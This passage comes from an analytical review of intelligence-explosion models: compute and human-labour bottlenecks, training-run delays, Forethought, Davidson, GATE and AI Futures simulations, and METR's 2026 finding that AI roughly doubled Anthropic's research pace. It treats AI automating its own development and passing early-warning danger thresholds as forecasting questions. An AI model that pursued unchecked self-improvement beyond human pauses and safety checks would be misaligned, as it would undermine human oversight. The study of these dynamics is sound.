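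Better software lets researchers run more useful experiments on the same compute only if those experiments don't also require more capable models. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale version, better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment but also makes the frontier model more capable. Efficiency appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem, noting that if the best model were a hypothetical GPT-12, experiments with models like GPT-3 might teach researchers very little.

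The answer may well lie between these cases. Suppose that each time software efficiency S doubles, the effective compute needed for a useful experiment rises by a factor of 2^θ. The number of experiments that fit on fixed chips then grows as S^(1−θ). If σ is below 1, this slower-growing input eventually limits progress, and the condition becomes r > 1/(1−θ). This means r must exceed 1 if θ = 0 and 2 if θ = 0.5, while no value of r is high enough if θ = 1. Nobody has measured θ, but the proposed tests of how well small-scale results carry over to larger scales would help estimate it.

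A developer could keep θ low by making existing models cheaper to run instead of more capable, which would increase the number of AI researchers but not their ability. It could also shift research towards prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less compute. Forethought argues that only one route to better AI has to avoid the compute shortage. That is reasonable, but the route that needs the least compute may not improve AI much.

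Forethought also mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI workers replace experiments by doing a neural network's calculations mentally. This shows that labour could replace compute in principle, but it doesn't help when the number of chips is fixed. The AI workers also run on chips, and would need far more compute to imitate the calculations than to run them directly.

### Work that only people can do

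The need for human work could hold back progress even if experiments took little compute. Tadepalli models research as a collection of tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. A fixed staff of L people and a fixed amount of inference compute, Z, do all the work. Here σ measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another, and it is below 1 because the tasks are complements.

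The general level of AI technology, A, determines two things:

- Efficiency, ν = c × A^η, is the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do. The exponent η is the percentage rise in efficiency from a 1% rise in A, and c is a constant.
- Capability, α = 1 − A^(−μ), is the share of tasks that AI can do. A 1% rise in A shrinks the share left to people by μ percent.

Technology itself follows the Jones equation, with A in place of S and research output R in place of L. An explosion then requires both

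r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The ratio r_E measures the returns to research in efficiency, and r_C measures them in capability.

Each condition comes from a ceiling on research output. For r_E, the ceiling is set by the total supply of labour, L + νZ, with AI labour counted in researcher-equivalents. Automating more tasks doesn't raise this ceiling, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as the human staff, research output can be at most ten times what the staff could achieve alone.

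The ceiling behind r_C comes from the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). If σ = 0.5, the maximum is four times what people could achieve alone when they still have to do half the tasks, and 100 times when they have to do a tenth. The ceiling rises because people can concentrate on fewer tasks.

Research output can't exceed either ceiling, so the one that rises more slowly eventually determines its growth. The long-run result therefore depends on the smaller of r_E and r_C.

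In Tadepalli's model, growth can accelerate indefinitely even though the tasks are complements and AI never takes over all of them. The number of human staff is fixed, but their share of the tasks keeps shrinking. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, growth can't accelerate indefinitely because experiment compute is fixed forever and the inputs are complements.

### Which condition is harder to meet

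Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives r_E = 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science benchmark falls 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to the average of three estimates based on training.

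No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates r_C from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. METR's timings of people show how work hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. From these, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute, and using σ = 0.61, Tadepalli gets an r_C of 3.45.

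Both conditions therefore hold at the central estimates, but r_E only just exceeds 1. Lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
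| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement in the literature. The more robust result is that r_E was the smaller ratio in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

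The choice of efficiency estimate can decide the result. r_E would rise to about 1.4 using only the inference-based estimate, and fall to about 0.1 using only the software gains that don't depend on scale. The lower figure may be too pessimistic because it comes from training older designs, but scale can't keep growing on fixed hardware.

The capability estimate has more room for error. Either of two changes alone would still leave r_C at about 1.35: setting σ to 0 instead of 0.61, or assuming that each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range. With both changes, r_C would be about 0.5. The central estimate relies on the METR timed tasks that took people longer than four hours, and there are only 15 of them.

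The time horizon may also be a poor measure of what remains for people to do, because some short tasks are hard to automate. Choosing a research direction, for example, might take an experienced person only minutes. If some share of the work stayed human forever, the capability condition would fail, but the limit on research output could still be high. With σ = 0.5 and 1% of tasks left to people, output could reach 10,000 times what people could achieve without AI. That assumes the whole staff could usefully work on the remaining 1%, which is doubtful if those tasks are a few decisions made by senior researchers.

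This model doesn't include experiment compute. If experiments are also essential, they add another limit on growth, and having r_E and r_C both above 1 would not be enough for an explosion. The number of useful experiments would also have to grow fast enough.

### Training runs that take months

Long training runs would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers could make each run shorter than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient. A developer uses a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

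Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. Suppose that if training took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double (λ − β = 0.2). To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer also has to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without training time, the developer now needs two, so training time matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

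This calculation assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. A separate simulation by Forethought considers a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before the model's capability becomes infinite:

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No training time | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
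|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training runs of about three months make the process more than three times as long in these examples. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are much shorter by the time it begins, or developers find large improvements that don't require a new run.

The simulation may still underestimate the delay. It assumes the developer can keep training the same model, so a new algorithm starts to help immediately. If the developer had to train each model from scratch, the benefit would come only at the end of the next run. But the simulation also leaves out better tools, prompts and methods of running models, which can speed up research without retraining.

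Developers also partly choose how long a training run lasts. Eth and Davidson expect them to prefer much shorter runs when progress is fast, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. On the same chips, however, a ten-day run uses a tenth of the compute of a 100-day run. With the same algorithms, the resulting model would score about nine ECI points lower, so algorithms would have to become ten times as efficient to make up for the shorter run.

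## Simulations that combine the parts

Many of the results so far assume a fixed number of chips. A simulation that covers several years can't do that, so it needs an equation for compute as well as one for software.

### From capability back to chips

Better models earn money that pays for chips, and they can also help people design and manufacture chips. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #190* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in *AI #192* he reported a $63 billion debt deal to supply the company with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The deal is worth almost a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, so lenders are in effect paying for chips now and expecting later models to earn the money back.

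The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Ten times the effective compute adds about nine points, so it should multiply revenue by 10^(9/15), or about four. If developers spend a fixed share of revenue on compute and chip prices don't change, a tenfold increase in compute brings in only enough money for a fourfold increase, so buying chips can't sustain growth by itself.

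It can amplify software progress, however. On these assumptions, compute is proportional to (S × C)^0.6, which means that C is proportional to S^1.5. If software efficiency triples in a year, compute grows about fivefold and effective compute about 16-fold, close to the growth rates in the first section's example. (This is weak evidence for the assumptions, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute serves customers.)

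This loop also lowers the threshold for an explosion. If AI does all the research, its labour, C × S, grows 2.5 times as fast as software efficiency. Growth therefore accelerates if r is above 0.4, whereas with fixed chips r has to be above 1.

That holds only if chip supply keeps up with spending. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and when spending grows faster than that, some of the money only raises prices. Zvi noted in October 2026 that buying AI chips can be much cheaper than renting them, which suggests that chips ready for immediate use are scarce.

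New chip designs and factories take years, so they matter mainly in slower scenarios. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out AI's contribution to chip research. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, thinks that if the model included it, progress from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would be quite unlikely to take more than five years.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

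The simplest forecasts based on compute have no feedback. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would require, partly by comparison with the human brain, and calculated when developers would have that much. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson added self-improvement to this approach in 2023, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's takeoff model includes compute spending, chip research and partial automation. Each step of the simulation works roughly as follows:

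1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
2. AI does those tasks alongside people, both in the general economy and in research on chips and software.
3. This research makes chips cheaper and software more efficient, while economic growth and investors' interest raise spending on compute.
4. Spending, chip prices and software efficiency determine the effective compute for the next step.

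The model therefore tracks several quantities at once, whereas the simple recurrence tracks only I. Its main output is the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate was that AI that can do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20%. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that increase would take 3.4 years without feedback and less time with it.

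John Crox's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2025) compares the model's assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI and finds that even 2043 now seems rather late, although self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect. If so, the error probably comes from ordinary inputs, such as compute and software growth, and is little evidence of whether Davidson modelled feedback correctly.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model covers the economy in more detail. It calculates how much of the world's output would be worth investing in chips and AI research, given the work that better AI could do. More investment leads to larger training runs, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. This raises output, which leaves more money for the next round of investment. The model's weakness is that it assumes investors make the best possible decisions, whereas real investors may doubt the forecast or be unable to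 borrow enough.

### Forethought's simulation of a software explosion

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* leaves out chip production and the economy. Its simulation starts when a developer can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and holds compute fixed from then on.

Each step is one doubling of software, however long that takes. The simulation

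- adds the current doubling time to the clock,
- multiplies the doubling time by 2^(m(1/r − 1)), and
- lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Here m is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles. Its median is 0.3. As before, doublings get faster only while r is above 1.

The simulation's r differs from the r of earlier sections because it already allows for the fixed supply of experiment compute. The simulation sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1 and gives labour half the weight, so its median r of 1.2 corresponds to λ/β = 2.4.

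With every input at its median value, the first doubling of software after full automation takes about 11 days, compared with three months before. Doubling is fastest after almost five months, when r reaches 1 and a doubling takes less than nine days. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year and about 11 times in the second. The recent pace was four doublings a year, and the model assumes that software caused half of all recent AI progress, so the first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress at the recent rate.

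The next table shows how that result changes if one input moves to either end of its range. In it, eight software doublings count as a year of overall progress.

| Input | Low value | High value | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress (median 8) | 2 | 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| r (median 1.2) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Factors of ten before the limit (median 11) | 6 | 16 | 3.4 to 5.2 |

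The value of r makes the most difference. At r = 3.6, software gets very close to its limit within four months, and the position of the limit becomes decisive only then. Changing m hardly affects the first-year result.

All of these ranges involve guesswork. Forethought based the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct answers imply software progress would become 10 times faster. A simple economic formula gives a factor of 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 to be conservative, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

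To set the limit, Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers takes 100 to a million times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. It adds a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people. For example, the brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too little training data by the standards of language models. Forethought regards this limit as its most uncertain input.

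To combine the uncertainties, it ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Assuming fixed compute makes these figures conservative, but other assumptions may be too optimistic, such as that people never pause the process for safety checks and that more effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in the past.

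Adding the time needed to retrain models changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. This effect is surprisingly small compared with the long delays in Forethought's other simulation of training runs, because this version assumes that the initial speed-up already allows for training time and changes only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. The adjustment also works in both directions, since a developer can lengthen training runs again as progress slows.

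In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit further away in this variant, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion more dramatic.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model also covers the years before full automation, so it can forecast dates. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how well it chooses which experiments to run (its "research taste"). AI and human labour then combine with experiment compute to improve software, which raises effective compute for the next step. Since August 2026, the model has also simulated the leading company's training runs. Better algorithms now help only after a new AI has finished training, which makes very fast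 takeoffs less likely.

Labour and compute combine in a formula similar to the CES function at σ = 1. METR (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a single researcher. If the researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times as productive, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Growth in physical compute and human staff is an input to the simulation. The group expects both to grow more slowly in later years, so if automation doesn't come soon, it could take much longer. The simulation uses revenue as a measure of capability, but revenue from better AI models doesn't increase spending on chips.

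The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates the compute requirement in three ways.

The original method chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and extrapolated METR's trend to it. But nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. The result also depends heavily on whether successive doublings get easier. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A comment on a critique by the pseudonymous writer titotal also highlights the parameter that controls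 this.

**Coding uplift.** The group now prefers to measure coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It subtracts 1, so that zero means no help, and assumes that the result grows roughly exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, uses an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. After the subtraction, the value must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A starting uplift of only 1.2 would delay it by a year, while a doubling time of 3.5 months would move it to November 2027.

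One reader of the August update objected that uplift, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without people. Engineers remain essential if AI can't do all of the coding, even if it does most of it very quickly. The model handles this by assuming AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. This assumption may be reasonable, but the uplift data can't confirm it.

The revenue method extrapolates the relation between the ECI and revenue, then uses a guess of how much the leading company will earn when it has an Automated Coder.

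All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He calls the answers independent, but the same person chose the inputs for each method, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made after adjusting the model's output by judgement, were

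| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model.

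The forecasts have changed a lot. Until early 2025, Kokotajlo expected human-level AI in 2027, but by August 2025 his median was the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The new model of December 2025 gave medians of May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as the Japanese technology editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his own median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data.

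一色 attributes the later dates forecast in December 2025 to limits on power, data centres and chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a different main reason. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The estimated strength of this feedback therefore changed the forecast by years, even though people would still do much of the work during that period.

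### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

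The group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone comes after an Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When the histories also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, growth was slower than usual and the date was later.

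Simpler methods also gave early dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating employees' estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected the milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments slowed development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that progress may be very fast but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

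Selecting histories in this way is reasonable if the model's equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. But when an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the equations may be wrong too, and the selected histories could match the past for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

The February date also depends on total acceleration being 1.7 times, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range would fit the August model much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

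### What each model takes as given

The four models give such different results partly because each calculates what another assumes:

| Model | Main assumptions | What it calculates | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Compute needed to automate all tasks | Spending, chip and software progress, automation | That compute requirement |
| GATE | Compute needed to automate all tasks | Investment, compute, economic output | That compute requirement |
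| Forethought | AI already does all the research; fixed compute | Software progress | r |
| AI Futures | Future growth of compute and human staff | Software progress, coding automation, research taste | How quickly AI takes over research |

Forethought's simulation starts at full automation, so it can't be used to predict when an explosion might begin. Davidson's model and GATE can give a date, but a tenfold error in the compute requirement shifts it by about ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and by more if growth is slower. The AI Futures model doesn't depend on a guess at this requirement based on the human brain, but it needs a reliable measure of how useful AI is to researchers.

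Forethought is somewhat more conservative than the *AI 2027* scenario, giving only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario. The forecasts from November 2026 don't directly contradict this, since they are mostly about when AI will take over research, while Forethought's are about what happens afterwards.

A modeller can also count feedback twice by accident. The AI Futures model used to assume that AI was not yet speeding up progress. Once AI began to help, the recent trend already included some of its effect, so fitting the model to that trend and then adding AI's contribution would have made the forecast too early. The group corrected this in August.

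### Forecasts compared with events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing the time it took to reach various levels with the time the scenario had allowed. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with newer data and some older predictions removed, the estimate had risen to 70–90%.

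The averaging method makes a considerable difference. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered less informative.

They also used the grades to forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 2.33 years, so an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. This assumes that the scenario will be too fast by the same factor in its first year and later, when AI is supposed to be doing most of the research.

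Most of the graded predictions test only the extrapolated trend. Benchmark scores, revenue and data-centre construction could have grown at the predicted pace without any feedback. The AI Futures model produces nearly exponential growth in uplift until AI gets close to automating coding. A model without feedback, fitted to the same data, would have made similar predictions for 2025 and received a similar grade.

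*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its author predicted in early 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but the author allowed for somewhat faster growth. New results soon made even this forecast look too low. They are evidence that the older trend no longer holds, but AI assistance is only one possible reason for the faster growth.

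Research uplift, which measures feedback more directly, was much further behind the scenario than the other metrics, at only about 17% of the predicted level in the first grading. This was partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

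A change that large in less than a year could mean that feedback strengthened very quickly, but it could also reflect a change in evidence, because the earlier grades relied on the group's own estimates of uplift and the November figure came from METR's estimate for one company. The November result is still the closest thing to a test of the feedback equation, and it counts against the August version, which predicted less acceleration.

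However, in the OpenAI data that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses, the length of real work tasks that AI could complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend had predicted.

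## Whether capability growth has accelerated

To decide whether capability growth has accelerated, we need to know whether the capability index is rising faster than its earlier trend and, if so, whether growth in compute accounts for all of the increase.

By the earlier estimates, frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and a tenfold increase adds about nine ECI points, so training compute adds roughly six points a year. Because this contribution is steady, the index accelerates only if compute starts to grow at a faster rate or something else improves faster. For instance, a developer that switched from fivefold to tenfold annual growth would gain about nine points a year from compute instead of six, even if its researchers worked as before.

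### The public record since 2024

Growth in the ECI sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The public index therefore shows a single acceleration, followed by fairly steady growth.

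Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It fits several curves to the historical data, including a straight line and a hyperbola (which gets steeper as it rises), and compares how well each one predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. This test is stricter than picking the date of a change after looking at the data, which can find a change even in random noise. A curve that bends only to fit noise will usually predict new data badly.

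Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. A new method can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research, and it also makes compute harder to account for. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which developers could scale up very quickly from a low base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, a developer can multiply it by ten and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

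METR's time horizons also suggest acceleration, but the size of the effect depends on where the trend begins. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated a doubling time of about seven months and allowed for anything from one to four doublings a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three figures in January 2026:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
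| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Working from the same update, *METR Time Horizons* puts the current rate at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024.

If growth had accelerated, the doubling time would get shorter with later start dates. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit, so errors in the newest ones matter more. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which implies a doubling every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 originally ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be eight months at the low end and about six weeks at the high end. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because the performance of different models is correlated, which METR (2026)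 notes makes comparisons between them more precise than the separate error bars imply.

The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 don't settle the question, because their lengths are only estimates.

### One jump or a lasting change

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic had fitted that trend, a straight line, to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The slope was about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of extra progress.

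Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations that don't involve AI speeding up research. The result could be a fluke, and a single model should hardly change anyone's estimate of the trend. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might have caught up. The company might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring progress forward but couldn't be repeated indefinitely. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large.

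That last explanation could account for the whole jump. Five times as much compute, on top of the usual growth, would add about six ECI points, and AECI points seem to be similar in size. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, was only one point above the old line.

It takes time to tell such a jump from a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year. The table shows how far it would rise with a one-off jump of six points, and how far with growth 1.9 times as fast:

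| Months since the change | One-off jump | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 20 | 27 |

The two are indistinguishable after six months and seven points apart after a year. The evidence therefore has to come from the models that followed Mythos Preview, and Anthropic hadn't released the most informative ones.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR was able to include those models. It investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which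 METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in each area, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its models. Zvi, citing METR's description, reports that it also had figures on headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

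In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's gain on benchmarks matches the gain between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also omits uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed, and the assumption made there can stretch or compress the part of the scale where the newest models are. Under METR's alternative assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

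METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members of the team disagreed, and METR says it would normally find a large acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so to accelerate that much, a company would probably have to expand some other input remarkably fast.

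The result considerably changed the expectations of people who had followed the subject closely. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Unreleased models and the system cards

Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The three internal models that finished training between July and October make that reading much harder to defend. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, these models should have been only a fixed distance above the earlier trend line. METR found that the three models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

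Whether growth appears to have accelerated depends on the models' dates as well as their scores. METR had the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which shows when the company could start using it for research. A constant delay between internal use and public release would shift the whole curve without changing its slope. But if the delay grew, a chart based on release dates would make progress look slower than it was.

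Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models:

| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |

The rising figures don't show that progress sped up again during the six weeks between the first and the last. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the step from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from adding the unreleased models. All three figures also lie within METR's confidence interval, and "at least 1.5" is compatible with both 1.7 and 1.9.

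According to Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company believed that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR's main figure instead compares the company with its own past, so both figures could be correct if hiring or other causes had also raised the pace.

According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

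Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Compute, hiring and AI assistance

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It presumably took the rapid shift towards reinforcement learning into account, since it had separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

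If training compute kept growing at its old rate, the other causes of capability growth must have sped up by more than Anthropic's index did. Suppose the index used to rise 14 points a year, six from training compute and eight from other causes. At 1.9 times the old pace, it rises about 27 points. If training compute still contributes six, the other causes now contribute 21, or 2.6 times as much as before. If the index instead sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's wider range, the other causes would have sped up by a factor of 1.5 or 4.5. These figures use the industry's compute growth because Anthropic's own isn't public.

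The "other causes" include AI assistance, experiment compute, data and the number of researchers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, according to Brinsa. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. An 80% share would mean that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate. Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and 1.9 times with it, so AI would multiply its present pace by about 1.6. This is below 2, which is consistent with Anthropic's August statement.

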